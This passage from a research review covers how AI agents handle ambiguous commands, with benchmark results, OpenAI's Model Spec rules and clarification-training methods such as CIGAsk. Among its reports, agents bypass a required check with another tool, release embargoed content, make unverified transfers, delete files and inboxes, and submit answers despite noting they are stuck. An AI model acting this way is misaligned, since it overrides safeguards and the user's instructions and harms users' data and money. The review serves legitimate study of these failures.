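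Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The two GPT models usually failed by acting confidently on a false belief. In the database tasks, 73% to 93% of their tool errors were calls to the right tool with the wrong values. Giving them someone to ask made little difference, because they rarely detected that anything was missing.

### Noticing but not asking

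A model can recognise an ambiguity and still answer as if there were none. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models identified between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, the models requested clarification on at most 5% of them.

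The models were worse at detecting ambiguity than the first result suggests, because several also labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels almost every question ambiguous will catch many real cases by chance. Answering a factual question straight away is often reasonable, since the user can follow up if the answer is about the wrong film, but deleting the wrong files is harder to undo.

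The models produced even fewer clarifying questions when they also received relevant passages from Wikipedia. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they also seemed to act as a sign that the question was answerable. The same could happen when an agent searches a user's files before acting. If it finds a folder called "old", it may take "delete the old photos" to mean that folder, even though the user could have meant other photos.

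Su and Cardie also compared the reasons that people and models gave for calling a question ambiguous. People often pointed to its scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", for example, could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. Models gave this reason much less often than people did, and more often said that several people or things shared a name. This suggests that models may miss the ambiguity in commands like "I'm done" and "clean this up", where the scope is usually unclear.

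The clearest evidence that an agent can notice a problem during a task without asking about it comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Elfeki and colleagues sorted failures into problems with tools, logic and what they called alignment. In 45% of its alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It was also the only model they tested that described a task as infeasible.

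Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks where the problem came to light only during the work. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already received the relevant evidence from a tool and then carried on. This is weaker evidence, because a model can receive a piece of information without recognising that it matters. Some of the logs are harder to explain that way:

- GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.
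- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a $500 transfer was missing, then made the transfer in the simulated account.
- Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool.

An agent may also notice that a command is ambiguous when it has no way to ask about it. In one test by Bao and colleagues, the user wanted a database column updated with a "sensible" value wherever two rows were "adequately related". The researchers had disabled questions in that run, as might happen when an agent works unattended overnight. A DeepSeek model wrote that the request was ambiguous, then treated rows as related if they showed the same number of games played, and changed the data. It would have been safer to leave the data alone and report the problem.

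### Asking badly

When agents do ask questions, the quality varies widely. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions and had GPT-4o play a user who had the complete issue. Llama asked about 2.6 questions per issue, many of them too general to help, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" DeepSeek's questions were so specific that an ordinary user often couldn't have answered them. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude needed fewer questions because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

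An agent can ask a good question and still make poor use of the answer. Sometimes the simulated user told Qwen which files to change, but Qwen still searched the code for them. It solved 52% of the issues where it had been told the files and 55% of the others. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't show that the answers did harm, but they evidently didn't help much.

In Elfeki and colleagues' programming tasks, only 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions matched a gap the researchers had planted. Some of the others may have been reasonable, because the researchers counted any question about something else as irrelevant. But a user who had to answer them all would probably soon lose patience.

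Bao and colleagues found that the chance to ask questions could even make agents less successful. In tasks that used online services, it lowered the average success rate for ambiguous wording by 25 percentage points. In operating-system and database tasks, however, it raised the average success rate by about 15 points when the wording was ambiguous and by almost 20 when a detail was missing or distorted.

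That average hides a sharp division between the models. The table shows success rates on the ambiguously worded requests to online services.

| Model | Could not ask | Could ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 51% |
| GLM-4.7 | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 75% | 32% |
| Llama 4 | 68% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 5% |

Three models barely changed, while three others accounted for most of the fall. According to Bao and colleagues, some agents stopped formatting their commands correctly once they could also write questions, so the software couldn't read the commands. Others gave up or asked the user for help when the service returned a technical error. A developer would have to fix these failures, but they don't show that users' answers misled the agents.

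### Which failure is most common?

Of the three failures, asking poor questions has the weakest evidence for being the main problem. In *Ambig-SWE*, all six models solved more of the shortened issues when they had to ask questions, with improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the complete issues, and Llama reached 54% even though its questions were vague. Most agents could therefore benefit from asking, but they rarely asked unless their instructions encouraged it.

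It is harder to tell whether the agents that stayed silent had noticed the gap. The evidence suggests that agents working on a task are more likely to have missed it. The GPT models tested by Elfeki and colleagues missed most gaps and seldom showed signs of doubt. Su and Cardie's results also fit this explanation better than the paper's title suggests, because a model that recognises an ambiguity when asked about it may not have noticed it while answering.

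Claude Opus 4.6 is the main exception, since its reasoning often showed that it recognized it was stuck. Developers therefore can't assume that one remedy will work for every model. An agent that doesn't look for gaps may improve if developers instruct it to check for missing information at the start and before each consequential action. Such instructions won't help much if the agent already notices gaps but tends to submit an answer anyway, though training may change that tendency.

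In *Ambig-SWE*, telling Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check carefully that it had all the necessary information cut the share of short issues it missed from 81% to 9%. The results don't show whether the model noticed more gaps or became more willing to ask about those it already noticed, because encouragement to ask can affect both.

### Do the results apply to current agents?

The tests vary widely in how recent their models are and in who answers the agent's questions.

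| Test | Newest models tested | Who answers the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nobody |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 3 Coder | GPT-4o, with the complete issue |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 | Language models playing five kinds of user |
| Elfeki and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of prepared answers |
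| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Nobody |

The models in the first two rows are old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to how current products behave. Those in the last two rows were among the strongest available in spring 2026, but more capable models have appeared since, and these tests don't measure their behavior.

Newer models are not always better at holding back when they should. Liu and colleagues compared older and newer models and found that the share of tasks on which they correctly held back rose by 13 points for Claude and 22 points for Gemini. Later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the tasks they should have done, but held back less reliably on the others. Across all 17 models, the ability to do a task was almost unrelated to the ability to recognize when not to do it. Developers therefore can't count on more capable models to hold back more reliably.

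Using simulated users mostly affects the results about how much asking helps. An agent that deletes a file without asking has failed no matter who would have answered. But an agent that asks may find a real person less helpful than GPT-4o, which had the full description of the problem and always replied. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may have been more cooperative than real users, so the gain of up to 74% is probably too optimistic for everyday use.

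Bao and colleagues tried to make their simulated users more varied. Some were precise, some hurried, some vague, some unsure of themselves, and some reluctant to give details. Agents succeeded in about 57% of tasks with reluctant users, compared with more than 67% with precise or hurried ones. But even the reluctant users had information about the original goal, whereas a real person may not have decided what they want.

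The simulated human in the tests by Elfeki and colleagues may have been too strict. It supplied the missing information if a question matched a gap on its list, and otherwise replied only "irrelevant question". A real coworker would probably have tried to work out what the agent needed, so these results may understate how useful asking can be. However, questions couldn't inconvenience any of the simulated users, while a real person's patience would limit how many an agent could ask.

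The requests in these tests also differ from "I'm done". Most were instructions to do something, with a detail removed or changed. None of the tests focuses on very short replies whose scope depends on the conversation. The results show that agents often act on incomplete commands, but an operator can't infer from these results how often a particular agent would shut down a shared server in response to "I'm done".

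### Accidents and their causes

Clarifying questions can only prevent accidents caused by the agent misunderstanding what the user wants. An agent can also forget an instruction or carry it out incorrectly, and the result may look the same. To find the cause, an investigator needs the user's exact words and a record of what the agent did.

#### Vague scope

In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't specify whether to clean up only the branches on the user's computer or also those on the server. Asking the user would have settled it.

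In another possible example, from February 2026, an agent reportedly deleted family photos after a user asked it to "organize" a desktop. The request didn't specify whether the agent could delete anything. If the agent treated deleting files as part of tidying up, it could have prevented the loss by asking "May I delete files, or only move them?" But if it was trying to move or rename the photos and used a faulty command, that question wouldn't have saved them, and the accident would count as an execution error even though the request was vague.

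#### A lost or ignored instruction

In the same month, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act on a user's behalf, reportedly deleted messages from a user's inbox even though the user had told it to check before acting. A clarifying question at the start would have added nothing, because the agent already had the instruction it needed.

Asking for approval just before the first deletion would have helped, but the agent skipped that step. Repeating the instruction is a weak safeguard if the agent can lose or ignore it again. Having the email software block deletions until the user approves them would be safer, because the block would still apply if the agent forgot the instruction.

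#### An execution error

In September 2026, an agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 files even though its instructions were clear. The agent made the error after it had understood the request, so asking the user what they meant wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

A confirmation message reading "This will delete 48,000 files" would alarm most people who had asked for a small change. But the software would have to calculate that number from the actual command the agent was about to run. If the agent wrote the message and misunderstood what the command did, the user would see a harmless description and approve a destructive action. A limit on how many files an agent can delete at once, and a backup it can't access, would protect the user even if nobody read the message.

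#### Acting before checking

The cancelled flight in the tests by Liu and colleagues had a different cause. Seven models cancelled the booking before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A question would have helped only before the cancellation, and the models had to check the instructions first to know that they needed to ask.

In the same tests, three models mistakenly tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and one of them gave the recipient as "IRS Tax Department". The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. A bank would normally want a person to approve a payment that large, however clear the instruction was, and the same requirement should apply to an agent with access to the account.

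## What developers tell and train models to do

A bank can require a person to approve every $5 million transfer, but nobody can list in advance every vague command people will give an AI agent. Developers therefore want the model to detect when an instruction is incomplete and choose sensibly between asking for clarification and going ahead. They write rules for how it should behave and train it to be more likely to ask.

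### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of its first examples is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as misunderstanding the task, as distinct from making mistakes while carrying it out. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

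OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default rule in the first version of the Model Spec. The version of 27 October 2025 has a section called "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The longer title adds the useful option of guessing and telling the user what the guess was.

OpenAI has since updated the document twice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the December 2025 update as mainly about teenagers, and the August 2026 update as covering teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do. The notes mention no change to the rules discussed here, although both updates included small edits.

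For ordinary conversation, OpenAI's rules favour assuming what a user means over asking. Models should look past the literal wording to the underlying intent, using the context, background knowledge and the user's history. For example, someone who pastes in an error message without instructions probably wants an explanation. When the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works for several readings or make "a safe guess". It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

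However, there are limits to how a model may act on what it infers a user wants. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach that colleague, but it may never contact them on its own initiative.

The rules are stricter when the model can act. If the user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise any irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. OpenAI added two sections about this in September 2025 and gave both its highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can switch them off.

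One section requires a *scope of autonomy*, an agreement about what the agent may do, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and check. A product can build this agreement in, for example through a setting that users turn on to let a coding assistant apply its changes automatically. Otherwise the agent can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the agent to book everything for a business trip to London. The agent first lists what it plans to book, assumes a preference for non-stop flights, suggests a budget of $4,000, and asks whether that is right, so that one answer covers many later decisions.

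The other section covers side effects. An agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, especially those it can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run.

OpenAI illustrates this with a user who wants to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read and deleting old promotional messages. OpenAI approves a reply that offers to list the newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them, but treats starting straight away as a violation.

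This command is much more explicit than "Clean up my Gmail", and the user could fairly object that they had already said "delete". The question is still reasonable, because the agent may be wrong about which newsletters the user reads. But an agent that questioned every command this explicit would constantly interrupt people. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

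The most precise line between asking and assuming appears in the rules for instructions that a model finds in a file or on a web page while working for a user:

- If the instruction is clearly unrelated to the task, ignore it.
- If the user clearly intends it and the risk is low, follow it.
- If the user might intend it but it could cause serious side effects, ask.
- Otherwise, make a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

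The last three would work equally well for commands that come directly from the user. Like the expected-cost rule, they base the choice on both the likely intent and the possible harm, but they don't use numbers.

### Applying the rules to "I'm done"

The rules are fairly clear that the coding agent should leave the test server running, say that it has done so, and offer to stop it. OpenAI wants agents to avoid disrupting people outside the conversation as well as the user, and that includes the two colleagues. If "I'm done" was a request to stop work that the agent has handed to other agents, those agents have to stop too.

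On the coaching course, the right response to "I'm done" depends on the previous message and how long ago the system sent it. When a model can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI tells it to lean towards treating the earlier conversation as still relevant, while considering the time between messages. A user who says "I'm done" two minutes after the system asks "Finished exercise 3?" is therefore answering that question, but the connection is much weaker after three days of silence.

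The model should also check with the user before taking an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a typing mistake, such as leaving out "not". Someone who meant to write "I'm not done" could easily send "I'm done", which is another reason not to end a course based on that message alone.

The rules are less helpful when a user complains about reminders. Their warning about misunderstandings focuses on irreversible harm, but failing to notice that someone wants to leave the program mostly causes small harms that add up. A model that avoided only irreversible harm could keep texting that person for weeks.

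Pausing the texts fits the rules better because OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can reverse on its own. The system can resume paused texts itself, but after a formal opt-out, the person may have to text "START".

An operator can also write its own instructions, which rank above the user's. It could tell the model to take "I'm done" to mean the exercise is finished when the message directly follows an exercise prompt, and otherwise to ask what the user means. That would probably resolve the ambiguity in most messages. The operator could instead tell the model to keep people on the course as long as possible.

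OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The underlying rule forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other AI companies as a goal of their own. A coaching company that built its service on the model would be neither OpenAI nor another AI company, so this rule alone doesn't settle what the model should do when such a company tells it to delay users who want to leave.

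### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its products don't yet fully behave as its Model Spec describes. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured this gap using 596 short test conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules. GPT-4o followed them in 72% of the conversations and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%.

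These figures are weak evidence of how agents handle vague commands, because the published test covers only text conversations and OpenAI measures agents' behaviour internally. The 596 conversations also cover 225 points, fewer than three conversations per point on average, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Independent tests, in which agents usually carried on despite incomplete instructions, are better evidence of how agents choose between asking and acting.

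Developers also have a commercial reason to keep clarifying questions rare. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it promised that the model would deliver what people asked for "with less back and forth". The model can also show its plan at the start, so a user who is watching can correct a misunderstanding while it works, without the model having to ask a question.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

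A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then often refine it with people's judgements. A rater reads a conversation with two possible replies and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and training pushes the first model towards replies that the second would score highly.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that this training process gives models little guidance about asking questions. Models learn mainly to answer, and raters tend to reward fluent wording without considering how much a question would reveal. So when models do ask, they favour safe, general questions that don't help much.

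Comparing single replies makes this worse, because the rater sees a clarifying question but not the better answer it would have led to. Suppose raters compare two replies to each of the 100 invented "I'm done" messages. One reply is "Well done, here's exercise 4", and the other asks whether the person has finished the exercise, is stopping for tonight or wants to leave. Even raters who know what the sender wanted will prefer the guess in the 70 cases where the sender had finished the exercise, so a model trained on their choices will learn to guess.

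With the penalties used earlier, though, guessing has a total penalty of 200, because it misses the ten people who want to leave, while asking everyone has a total penalty of 100. The comparisons don't show this difference because each one records only which reply won, so saving somebody a moment counts as much as letting somebody leave. Real raters usually don't know what the sender wanted either, so they may well assume the most common reading and prefer the guess even more often.

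### Instructions and examples

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ask. The next easiest is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further, here on example conversations in which an assistant asks good questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried both with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Their main test contains 1,952 questions about financial documents, some of which leave out a necessary detail. In one, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", a tax figure, but the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o played the user and was given the intended year.

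The table shows how often each version asked a clarifying question. The answer score measures how closely the final answer's wording matches that of the correct answer, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Told to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
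| Told to choose whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |

When the model could choose, it asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Asking every time made its answers worse than never asking. Poor clarifying questions may be part of the reason. In the carryforward example, a prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", the simulated user repeated the request, and the model then gave a wrong figure.

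The last row is the most surprising because the model never asked a clarifying question, even after the researchers fine-tuned it on about 1,300 conversations chosen to demonstrate clarification. The examples improved its answers but didn't teach it when to ask.

Larger models can respond better to instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in software tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, but the same prompt made another model ask for clarification on nearly every request. Developers should therefore test each prompt by measuring how often the model asks about clear requests and ambiguous ones.

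### Judging a reply by what happens next

Raters may undervalue questions because they never see what follows. In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed letting the conversation continue before judging the replies. According to Li and colleagues, the method simulates later turns and uses them to relabel which reply was better.

On the coaching course, a simulated sender would answer the system's question with "tonight", and the system would send nothing until the next day. That outcome would then be compared with one in which another exercise arrived when the person wanted to stop. This comparison credits the question with preventing the misunderstanding.

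Li and colleagues object that the method still records only which reply was better. In the example with 100 messages, the guess could therefore still win 70 comparisons to 30 if the trouble of answering a question is enough to decide those 70. Seeing the whole conversation corrects the rater's judgement of each case, but the comparisons still don't record how much harm each mistake does.

A related result suggests that rewarding the eventual outcome may not be enough by itself to teach a model to ask for clarification. Li and colleagues trained their fine-tuned model with a reward based only on its final answer, after any questions and replies. The model asked for clarification on just 8.7% of the ambiguous questions, probably because this form of training can only reinforce what a model tries, and a model that almost never asks has few chances to be rewarded for asking.

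### Rewarding questions for the information they bring

Developers can also reward the question itself. Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to act as a *clarifier* that works alongside an agent. The agent handles simulated customer-service tasks for a shop or an airline, starting from a vague request. Training takes five steps:

1. The agent uses a tool, for example to look up an order, and the clarifier reads the conversation and the result.
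2. The clarifier writes a question or decides that none is necessary.
3. A simulated user, who knows the customer's true goal, answers the question.
4. The clarifier calculates how probable it finds a written description of that goal, first without the question and answer and then with them.
5. The reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, divided by the length of the description.

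In symbols, where *G* is the description of the goal, *L* is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer:

*R* = (1/*L*) [ln *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − ln *P*(*G* | *x*)]

Suppose the average log-probability per token of the true goal rises from −1.2 before the question to −0.9 after the answer. The reward is 0.3, which means each token has become about 35% more probable on average. Not asking gives a reward of 0. An irrelevant exchange can give a negative reward because it distracts the model from the information it already had, so the clarifier learns not to ask when it has enough information.

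Deng and colleagues had the simulated user give details only when a question was specific and relevant. If it revealed the goal in reply to any question, the clarifier could earn a high reward by asking "Can you tell me more?"

The next table shows the results with one agent, Qwen3-8B, averaged over the shop and airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
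| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained with an AI judge of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gained | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent got the full request at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one, and the agent did almost as well as it did when given the full request at the start. Training with a judge of question quality lowered the success rate, which fits the argument that a question can look good without being informative.

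However, the system completed only about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks with a clarifier than without one.

Deng and colleagues also paired the clarifier with four other agents. They report an average gain of 3.7 percentage points across all five agents, with only 0.3 extra steps per task, although the five individual gains they list average about 3.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 33.3% to 39.7%. A bigger, untrained clarifier helped that agent just as much but asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7. This suggests that for a strong agent, the main benefit of training the clarifier may be that it asks fewer questions.

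In another experiment, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions. The success rate rose from about 15% when the agent could ask none to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose further. They suggest that too many questions fill the conversation with material that distracts the agent. Asking too much can therefore lower the success rate even when the simulated user never loses patience.

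Information gain also differs from the value of information in the expected-cost rule. A question that separates "exercise complete" from "stop for tonight" could earn a high reward even though the answer hardly matters. Rewarding information gain trains a model to ask informative questions, but a developer still has to teach it which mistakes are serious.

### CIGAsk

Li and colleagues combine three rewards in a method called CIGAsk. One is for the final answer, one is for how much each question helped, and one is for asking at the right time. For a conversation with one question, they add up to:

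reward = *F* + 0.3 × *IG* + *B*

*F* is the score for the final answer, from 0 to 1. *IG*, the information gain, compares how probable the right answer looks with and without the user's reply:

*IG* = ln *P*(right answer | with the reply) − ln *P*(right answer | without the reply)

Li and colleagues limit *IG* to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can earn at most 0.6 and lose at most 0.15. *B* depends on whether people labelled the request ambiguous. It is +0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, 0 if it answers a clear one directly, and −0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

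Suppose someone writes "I'm done" in open chat, meaning they want to stop for the night. At first, the model gives that reading a probability of 0.20. It asks "Next exercise, or stop for tonight?", the person replies "tonight", and the probability rises to 0.80. The information gain is ln(0.80/0.20), about 1.39, and earns 0.42. A vague question such as "Can you say more?" might raise the probability only to 0.21 and earn 0.01. The table compares these with other possible outcomes.

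| Request | What the model does | *F* | 0.3 × *IG* | *B* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks a useful question and acts correctly | 1 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.72 |
| Ambiguous | Asks a vague question and acts wrongly | 0 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Clear | Acts correctly without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
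| Clear | Asks needlessly, then acts correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |

A vague question seems to do better than a wrong guess, so training could teach the model to ask pointless questions. CIGAsk reduces this risk by having the model make five attempts at each request and reinforcing those that do better than the average of the five.

Suppose one attempt asks the useful question, one asks the vague question and three guess wrongly. Without the information term, the rewards are 1.3 for the useful question, 0.3 for the vague one and −0.3 for each wrong guess. CIGAsk subtracts the mean, 0.14, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.62. The results are about +1.86, +0.26 and −0.70, in the same order.

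It then compares the two questions' information rewards in the same way, giving the useful question +1 and the vague one −1. The useful question ends up with +2.86 and the vague one with −0.74, about the same as a wrong guess. Training therefore discourages the vague question, but only because another attempt contained a better one.

In the test on financial documents, the 7-billion-parameter model's answer score was 0.58 after fine-tuning, and CIGAsk raised it to 0.80. The model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions, up from none before. In the carryforward example, it asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

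When trained without the reward for asking at the right time, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Its clarifying questions also failed about twice as often, mostly because it answered them itself or wrote a statement instead of a question. When trained without the information reward, it still asked for clarification on 76%, but its answers after asking scored 0.70 instead of 0.77.

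Li and colleagues use a fixed copy of the model to calculate the information gain. When they let the model under training score its own clarifying questions, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous queries, and its answer score fell to 0.61. They argue that the reward becomes unreliable if the scorer keeps changing. But Deng and colleagues let their clarifier score its own questions, and its rewards rose steadily. The two methods differ in many other ways, so it isn't clear when a fixed scorer is necessary.

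Both methods also depend on a cooperative simulated user. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model in that role, the share of ambiguous questions that CIGAsk asked about fell to 46%. The small model's answers matched the user's true intent in only one of eight cases checked. For example, it replied "Research and development" when the user meant sales and administrative expenses. A model that gets wrong answers to good questions learns to ask less. Real people sometimes answer carelessly too, so training on real conversations could cause the same problem.

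### How many questions are needless

A model trained to ask clarifying questions can easily ask too many. The next table gives the clarification rates for such models, including an earlier method called SGP, on questions from the same collection of financial documents. The SGP figures come from a test with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions.

| Method and model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
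|---|---|---|
| SGP, Gemma-2-9B | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk, Gemma-2-9B | 81.3% | 3.1% |
| CIGAsk, Zephyr-7B | 71.2% | 4.4% |

Because only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, a model that asks for clarification on 26% of the clear ones asks many needless questions. Out of 100 requests, the Qwen model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be needless. For the Gemma model, about one in six would be needless.

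If these rates applied to the coaching course, a person who clearly reported finishing an exercise on each of 84 evenings would get about 22 needless questions from the Qwen model and two or three from the Gemma model. Twenty-two would probably annoy most people, while two or three seems tolerable. Li and colleagues trained both models the same way and ran each version only once, so the results don't show whether the difference comes from the models or from chance. A developer would have to measure the rate for each new model.

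The Qwen model asked clarifying questions much less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, 5.6% and 9.4% of the time. Some of its questions were sensible, such as asking which year the user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month". But the second set comes from the same source as another collection in which people labelled 79% of the questions ambiguous, so the model may have failed to ask about many that needed clarifying.

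Changing the size of the bonus and penalty wasn't a simple way to control how often the model asked, because a stronger incentive didn't always produce more questions. With 0.1 instead of 0.3, the Qwen model asked about 68% of the ambiguous questions and 18% of the clear ones. With 0.5, it asked about 79% and 19%.

Labelling is also difficult because annotators have to decide in advance which requests are ambiguous. Li and colleagues warn that a model may learn those judgements and treat people unevenly if their usual phrasing differs from what the annotators expected. Annotators would have to label "I'm done" together with its context, or the model would learn to ask either every user who says it for clarification or none of them.

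CIGAsk's bonus term also subtracts 0.3 both for asking a needless question and for failing to ask a necessary one, whatever the request is about. That may be reasonable for questions about financial tables, where the worst outcome in the test is a wrong figure. An operator training a model for the coaching course would need a much larger penalty for ending the course without asking than for checking with someone who had only finished an exercise.
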